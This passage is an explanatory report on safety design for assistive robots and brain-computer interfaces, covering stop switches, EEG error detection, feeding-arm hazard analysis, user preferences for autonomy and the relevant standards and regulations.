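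A separate switch would avoid this shared failure, but the user needs a second movement they can make reliably while driving the device. Someone who steers with a straw might be able to press a switch with their cheek. The switch has to stay within reach when they slump or slide in the seat, and be usable when they are tired. It must also be hard to trigger with a spasm, but a switch that is too stiff may be impossible to press in an emergency. Some people have no second movement to spare and may need a carer with a stop button.

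Alternatively, the device can move only while the user keeps giving a signal, so that it stops if the user lets go or faints, or if a cable comes loose. But holding a signal is tiring, and nobody can blow into a straw for a whole trip down a corridor. This rule also conflicts with VOSA and with Liu and colleagues' system, where letting go means the device may continue. A person who uses two devices with opposite rules could easily make a dangerous mistake.

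### Brain responses to a mistake

A user's brain activity may provide a correction without any movement. An error-related potential is a brain response, measurable at the scalp, that follows an event the person perceives as a mistake. According to Expansión's *La IA llega a un nuevo nivel* (2026), it appears before the person can physically correct the mistake.

Software detects it by scoring a short stretch of EEG after each movement of the device. A classifier learns to do this from labelled recordings of the same person watching right and wrong movements. Designers choose the score at which the software reports an error, and a lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The method works best when the mistake has a clear starting time. A slow drift towards the wrong cup may not have one, and a user who is looking away may not produce the response.

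Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues at MIT and Boston University gave an early demonstration in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017). Untrained people watched Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, choose between two objects. When the software detected an error response in the person's EEG, the robot switched to the other object. If the software misread the response, the person saw the robot make a second mistake and produced another response. Using this second response greatly improved classification. An error response was enough to identify the right object because there were only two, whereas with five it would rule out only one.

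Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia have tried to learn more from the signal. Their paper, *Neural Value Alignment* (2026), distinguishes a response to a wrong goal (a reward prediction error) from a response to an unexpected method (a state prediction error). If a user wants the cup and the arm brings the tissues, the user should show a reward prediction error, and the robot could then choose a new goal. If the arm brings the cup by an odd route, the user should show a state prediction error, and the robot could keep the goal but change its route.

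The team recorded EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks, and found different patterns for each of the two kinds of error and for both together. Uko (2026) writes in *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* that the system might let an AI correct itself in real time. So far, the evidence for correction comes from simulations, in which the method adapted faster than existing ones when a person's goal suddenly changed or some brain feedback was missing. KAIST's announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it's hard to tell how well this would work with a real robot.

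Robots can also learn from error responses over many attempts, as in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025). Expansión describes a system from Oklahoma State University that can make immediate corrections by slowing the robot, stopping it or returning more control to the user. Formal safety limits are meant to keep a misread brain signal from causing a riskier reaction.

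### Why pausing is often wiser than reversing

Even a fairly good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot takes 100 actions, 90 of them correct. The detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct actions. It therefore catches 8 errors and interrupts 18 correct actions, so fewer than one in three of its alarms are real.

The robot could ignore the alarms, reverse every flagged action, or pause and let the user confirm or cancel. Assume that reversing a wrong action makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong, and that users always answer correctly after a pause. If a wrong result has a cost of 10 and a pause has a cost of 1, the totals are:

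| Response to an alarm | Wrong results | Pauses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse the action | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Pause | 2 | 26 | 46 |

Reversing doubles the number of wrong results, because it spoils 18 correct actions and repairs only 8 wrong ones. Pausing has the lowest total penalty here, but that depends on how easily the user can respond. If each pause carried a penalty of more than about 3, perhaps because the user answers through a slow single switch, ignoring the detector would be better.

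The newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), in *When a brain interface should undo a command*, gives a general rule. If p is the share of actions that are wrong, t the share of errors the detector catches and f the share of correct actions it flags, automatic reversal reduces errors only when

p > f / (t + f).

For the detector above, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 20%, twice the robot's error rate.

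The newsletter applies the rule to an experiment by Weger and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes inside the heads of ten people being monitored for epilepsy. The participants made grasping movements to change lanes in a racing game. Two of them also played with live correction, which returned the car to its original lane when the software detected an error. Their combined results improved, though the two did not benefit equally.

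For those two people, the detector caught about 75% of wrong lane changes and flagged 5% of correct ones, which puts the threshold at 6.25%. Reversal would cut a 10% error rate to 7%, but raise a 1% error rate to 5.2%. An undo function that helps with a poor decoder can therefore add errors once the decoder improves. It also doesn't fix missed commands, which the researchers left out because they couldn't reliably identify them.

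The software can interpret an alarm better if it takes its own confidence into account. With the detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct actions, an alarm means a 73% chance of error if the guess was 60% likely to be right, but only a 4% chance if the guess was 99% likely to be right. If the software's confidence is calibrated, reversing the action might make sense in the first case but not in the second.

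*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that an average improvement from EEG doesn't justify using it for every decision. It measures how much adding EEG improves or worsens each prediction, and checks whether any gain comes from the brain signal that belongs to that decision.

Timing limits all of these methods, because an error-related potential follows the event that evokes it. In the racing game, players had about three or four seconds to react to an obstacle, so a late correction could still help. When an arm is pouring tea, a response to the first splash comes too late to prevent it. If the arm highlights the cup it is about to fill and waits, the highlight might evoke the response before any tea is poured.

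## Choosing the balance for a device and its user

Almost every protection against a wrong guess also has a drawback for the user. Confirming each action takes effort, slowing the arm makes tasks take longer, and restricting where it can go rules out movements the user may want. A design team has to decide which of these drawbacks are acceptable for people whose bodies and wishes differ. Makers of medical devices usually start with a risk analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management.

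ISO 14971 separates a hazard (a possible source of harm) from a hazardous situation (someone is exposed to it) and from the harm itself. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The manufacturer has to identify hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate the risks, reduce them where necessary and judge the remaining risk. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to define its own criteria.

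### A fork moving towards the face

A feeding arm is a hard case because its whole purpose is to bring a fork to someone's face. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, describe an arm that spears a piece of fruit, points a camera on its wrist at the user and, in its most automatic mode, approaches when it detects an open mouth. But people also open their mouths to talk, yawn and cough. A hazard analysis for one such mistake might look like this:

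| Step | Feeding arm |
|---|---|
| Unintended input | The user opens their mouth to answer a friend |
| Wrong inference | The software concludes that they want the next bite |
| Movement | The arm brings the fork towards their mouth |
| Possible injury | The user turns their head, and the fork hits their lip or eye |
| Protective measure | The arm waits for a switch press before its final approach |
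| Remaining risk | A spasm presses the switch, or the user presses it out of habit |
| Cost to the user | One extra press for every bite |

To judge whether the switch is worth having, the team needs rough probabilities. As an invented example, say the arm makes two unwanted approaches per meal, 1 in 100 of them ends with the fork hitting the user's face, and 1 in 50 of those contacts causes an injury that needs treatment. The expected number of injuries per meal is 2 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Someone who eats 1,000 meals a year with the arm would then have an injury about every two and a half years. The team could compare two measures:

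| Design | Injuries a year among 1,000 users | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 400 | None |
| Switch that stops 95% of unwanted approaches | 20 | 40 presses in a 40-bite meal |
| Blunt utensil that makes injury ten times less likely | 40 | Some foods become hard to pick up |
| Both | 2 | Both |

At three seconds a press, the switch adds two minutes to the meal. A user who has to wait for a moving highlight might need 15 seconds a press, which would add ten minutes. Meals with such an arm are already long. Trials in the feeding study averaged a minute and a half, so forty bites would take an hour.

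Under ISO 14971, the team should change the design first, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. It should try the blunt utensil before the switch, and it can't just print a warning not to talk while eating. It also has to check whether a measure creates new risks. For example, a fork that waits for a switch press may stay near the user's face longer.

Some measures suit only some users. If the fork stopped just outside the mouth, many people could lean forward to take the food. But two of the ten people who tried the arm in person had little or no neck movement and needed the food placed inside their mouths.

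Bhattacharjee and colleagues protected their participants with a virtual box around the face that the arm had to avoid, a force threshold that stopped the arm as soon as the fork touched anything on its way, and an operator nearby who could stop it. A home version could keep the box and the threshold, but always needing an operator would defeat much of the device's purpose.

### When poor usability becomes a hazard

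By the thirtieth bite, a user may press the switch out of habit, without checking what the arm is doing. If the switch then stops only 50% of unwanted approaches instead of 95%, injuries among 1,000 users rise from 20 a year to 200, even though each user still makes all forty presses.

IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A use error under this definition isn't necessarily the user's fault. The standard requires the manufacturer to describe the intended users and settings, identify use errors that could cause harm, test the interface during development and evaluate the final version in the scenarios that matter for safety. For the feeding arm, those scenarios should include a conversation at the table, and the participants should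 include people who can't move their heads away.

If a user opens their mouth to talk and the device makes an unwanted approach, that event belongs in the analyses for both standards. Usability specialists might call it a software fault, while software engineers might call it a use error, so both might leave it out.

Usability tests are much better at finding errors than at measuring injuries. If fifteen people each ate one meal with the unprotected arm, the team would expect to see about 30 unwanted approaches but would have only about a 0.6% chance of seeing an injury. The team would have to estimate the injury rate from the errors it saw.

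### How much help people want

In the study of preferences for the feeding arm, ten people aged 28 to 57 with limited mobility tried the arm, and eight others watched videos of an actor using it. In the least automatic mode, the user chose how to spear the food, at what angle to receive it and when the arm should approach. Three other modes each automated one of these choices, and the researchers showed each with and without a deliberate error.

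Participants showed no clear preference for more automation, and none of the differences between modes was statistically significant. They thought the least automatic mode took more effort than the fully automatic one, but automating a single choice didn't seem to help. On average, they would accept failure rates of about 30% for pick-ups and about 25% for transfers to the mouth. Nobody noticed the timing error, a five-second delay.

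Those tolerances can't serve as limits for dangerous errors, because the robot recovered from each staged failure after one try. The comparison also favoured user control, because the researchers had tuned the arm so that any choice the user made would work. Even the least automatic mode automated most of the task. One participant, who owned an arm with no automation, said he would need about 45 minutes to bring a single piece of fruit to his mouth with it.

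Better performance did not go with higher satisfaction in a three-week study from 2010, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues randomly divided ten people with spinal cord injuries into two groups, which both used a robotic arm to pick up six household objects from two shelves. One group clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. The other group directed the gripper's position and rotation themselves. Both groups had weekly sessions of one to two hours.

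The automatic group was faster and needed fewer clicks, but the manual group reported slightly greater benefits. On a scale from −3 to +3, the device's average effect on people's lives was 2.19 in the manual group and 2.00 in the automatic group. Kim and colleagues conclude that better performance didn't bring more satisfaction. The 0.19 gap is weak evidence for this, partly because nobody used both modes. If each group had five people, the reported spread gives the gap a standard error of about 0.32, so it could easily be chance.

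Needing more clicks was much more strongly associated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.90) than in the manual group (−0.30). The groups were very small, but people may tolerate their own errors more readily than the machine's.

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, found something close to the reverse. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs to have two simulated robots serve them food and drinks. With the least automation, they steered by gaze, selected objects by gaze and chose actions through EEG. With shared autonomy, they picked a destination and the robot drove there. With full automation, they chose a meal and a drink through EEG, and the robot did the rest. Each of the 15 pairs tried all three:

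| | Least automation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Other failures | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Participants generally preferred full automation and found it the least work, even though it failed in five trials, a third of those it ran. A trial could fail only through a wrong item or a missed deadline, so these five failures must have been deliveries of the wrong food or drink. Participants might have felt differently if a wrong item had mattered more to them, for example because they were hungry or had an allergy.

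Success didn't differ significantly between shared autonomy and full automation. Full automation used EEG to choose the item, with a decoder that was right only 59% of the time in tests with two options, while shared autonomy used gaze. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that gaze selection might have narrowed the gap. Ratings of control favoured shared autonomy, but not significantly.

Preferences also vary with impairment and circumstances. In the feeding study, the six people with greater mobility limitations gave significantly higher ratings than the other four for control, effort and the average of the autonomy questions. People preferred spoken commands when eating alone and a screen when eating with others, partly because the voice system interrupted conversation. *Preserving Sense of Agency*, which compares four levels of robot autonomy across household tasks, reports that people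 wanted significantly more control in risky situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. A single setting for how much the device helps would not accommodate these differences.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Adults without disabilities eat with sharp forks and drink very hot tea without asking anyone. Many disability advocates argue that disabled people should have the same freedom, which they call the dignity of risk, a phrase Robert Perske introduced in 1972. Users also know what life is like without the device. One participant in the feeding study said the arm had limitations but "totally beats going hungry". Manufacturers get the blame when their device injures someone, but seldom when an overcautious device leaves someone waiting for a carer, so they may well choose too much protection if they decide alone.

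However, manufacturers and clinicians can know about risks that users won't discover by trying a device. With the switch in the invented example, one user would expect an injury every 50 years, while a maker with 1,000 users would expect 20 a year. The user would learn almost nothing about that risk from a week's trial at home. The device could also injure other people, such as a child who reaches across the table, and the user can't accept that risk on their behalf.

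The remark about going hungry supports this side too. If someone accepts a risk because they have no good alternative, that doesn't excuse a maker who could have removed it cheaply.

It is reasonable to let users decide about speed, interruptions and dropped food, which they can judge for themselves. Makers should prevent serious injuries when they can do so with little burden on the user, and limit risks to other people. The decision is harder when a serious risk falls only on the user and removing it would stop the device from doing its job. For example, someone who can't lean forward needs the device to put the fork inside their mouth. If the maker has looked for a safer design and explains the remaining risk plainly, the user should probably have the final say.

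Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can weigh a risk against the device's medical benefit when it can't practicably reduce that risk any further. But the manufacturer makes that judgment, so the result depends on whether it asks users how much they value independence.

### Letting users adjust the help

If people want different amounts of help, designers could let them adjust it. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes a test of a similar approach with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Participants first tried a robot arm without help and at three preset levels. They then asked for "more" or "less" help, and an operator changed the settings. The adjustments took ten minutes on average, and everyone found a setting they were happy with.

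When people readjusted the arm for a second task, injured people tended to increase the help and uninjured people tended to reduce it, even though this slowed them down. With the personal settings, the difference in completion time between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the groups' performance statistically equivalent, but a study with only four injured people could easily miss a real difference.

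They also argue that some people gave up speed for control. In 7 of 34 rounds of adjustment, the chosen setting was slower than the maximum by at least one standard error. If the two settings were equally fast, chance would produce a gap that large in about one round in six, so this is weak evidence. The uninjured group's choice of less help on the second task is better evidence.

The dial has a hidden danger. Three numbers controlled the help in this system: the confidence at which it began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum itself. A request for "more" changed all three. Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.3 and rises steadily to a maximum machine share of 0.6 at a confidence of 0.7. At a confidence of 0.5, the machine's share is

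0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.30.

One request for "more" lowers both confidence levels by 0.1 and raises the maximum by 0.1, so the share becomes

0.7 × (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.53.

At that share, a full push can no longer stop the arm if the machine drives it as fast as the user can. Someone who wanted a little more help has also unknowingly accepted help based on weaker evidence and an arm they can't overpower. A safer dial would change how much the machine helps without lowering the confidence it needs to act, and would always let the user stop the arm.

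People also change how they steer when the assistance changes. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people, mostly students, pop moving bubbles on a screen with three levels of assistance. Participants popped more bubbles with more assistance, and described changing their strategies to suit it. In a second study, people managed to pick up a cup with a robot arm even though the assistance pulled towards the wrong places. This ability to adapt is good for safety, but it complicates intent inference, because software that learned from someone's unassisted steering may misinterpret their input once they have adapted. A setting chosen in ten minutes may also stop suiting them after a month of practice.

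Software can measure users' errors and adjust itself instead of asking them what they want. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall) tested this with two people with spinal cord injuries who steered a robot arm through a sip-and-puff straw. The software modelled each person's breath errors, as in the earlier on-screen study of sip-and-puff users, but intervened only when a command would have caused a collision. It then either substituted its estimate of the intended command or blocked the movement.

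Each participant moved a cup from a shelf to a table twice with this help and twice without:

| | Woman, 40: unaided | Woman, 40: helped | Man, 58: unaided | Man, 58: helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Mode switches | 83 | 94 | 261 | 377 |
| Average time | 143 s | 137 s | 492 s | 351 s |

The help prevented every collision and saved the man more than two minutes per attempt, but the participants felt that the robot was obstructing them. Mode switches also rose, perhaps because the software sometimes guessed the wrong command. It substituted its own guess unless its uncertainty exceeded 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two possible commands, that rule would allow a substitution even if the software gave its guess only a 68% chance of being right. The paper also claims lower mental workload, but the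 scores fell only from 52.3 to 49.5 and from 8.8 to 8.6, which is weak evidence with two participants.

Nejati Javaremi and colleagues recommend explaining to users what the software is doing. Designers could also let users decide in advance when it acts on its own. *Preserving Sense of Agency* reports that people kept a strong sense of control over a robot they had programmed themselves, even though it then acted autonomously. Someone who wants a say in each meal without deciding at every bite could set a feeding arm to approach automatically when they eat alone and to wait for a press when they have company.

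Letting users adjust how much the device helps can therefore settle much of the disagreement about speed, effort and control. But a user's preference can't settle how much risk a visiting child should face, and users won't notice a low injury rate from their own experience. The device must therefore keep its limits on these risks fixed, whatever level of help the user chooses.

### What the rules cover

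Few rules for these devices deal directly with misread intent. The international standard for service robots, ISO 13482, mostly concerns physical results, such as contact between a robot and a person. The 2014 edition also lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, which could include fetching the wrong cup. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, excludes medical uses, so it wouldn't cover a feeding arm sold as a medical device. ISO registered the final draft of this edition for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

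The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Most of its safety requirements concern physical dangers, but machines that learn and operate with varying levels of autonomy must also, where relevant, respond appropriately to people and communicate what they are going to do in a way their operators can understand. This would help users catch a wrong guess, though the regulation doesn't limit how often a machine may guess wrong. Medical devices that are also machines must meet the regulation's requirements where these are more specific than the EU's medical device rules.

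In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding guidance for developers on laboratory tests and clinical studies of implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputations. It covers software, risk management and usability as well as the implant's physical safety, so developers should consider wrongly decoded movements. It doesn't set a maximum error rate.

China's first national standard for BCI medical devices took effect on 1 January 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *Brain-computer interface technology sees broader application, benefiting patients*, it defines what counts as such a device, classifies the technical approaches and standardises terms for recording and decoding brain signals. Shared definitions could make error rates easier to compare, but they don't protect users from wrong movements.

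China also published a draft mandatory standard for car controls in February 2026. Huang reports that it would require 19 physical controls, including those for gear selection, lights, wipers and emergency window opening, so that drivers can find them without looking. About 85% of new cars in China had voice control in 2025, so the rule would give many drivers another way to act when the software misunderstands them. As described, it wouldn't stop a voice command from switching off the headlights or help a person who can't reach the controls. It was still a draft when Huang wrote about it in July 2026.

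Rules also depend on evidence, which is limited for implants that people use for years. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews implants that penetrate the brain, rest on its surface or sit in its veins. The studies are small, and different studies sometimes include the same people. Long-term monitoring is incomplete, and studies measure exposure differently, which makes complication rates hard to compare. Tu proposes that studies collect a common set of data from before implantation until the end of use, but says this set needs testing at several centres before it can shape formal guidance.

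For devices that move, those records should also include wrong movements and hours of use. If a study recorded no dangerous movements in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a person who used the device four hours a day would face about four dangerous movements a year.
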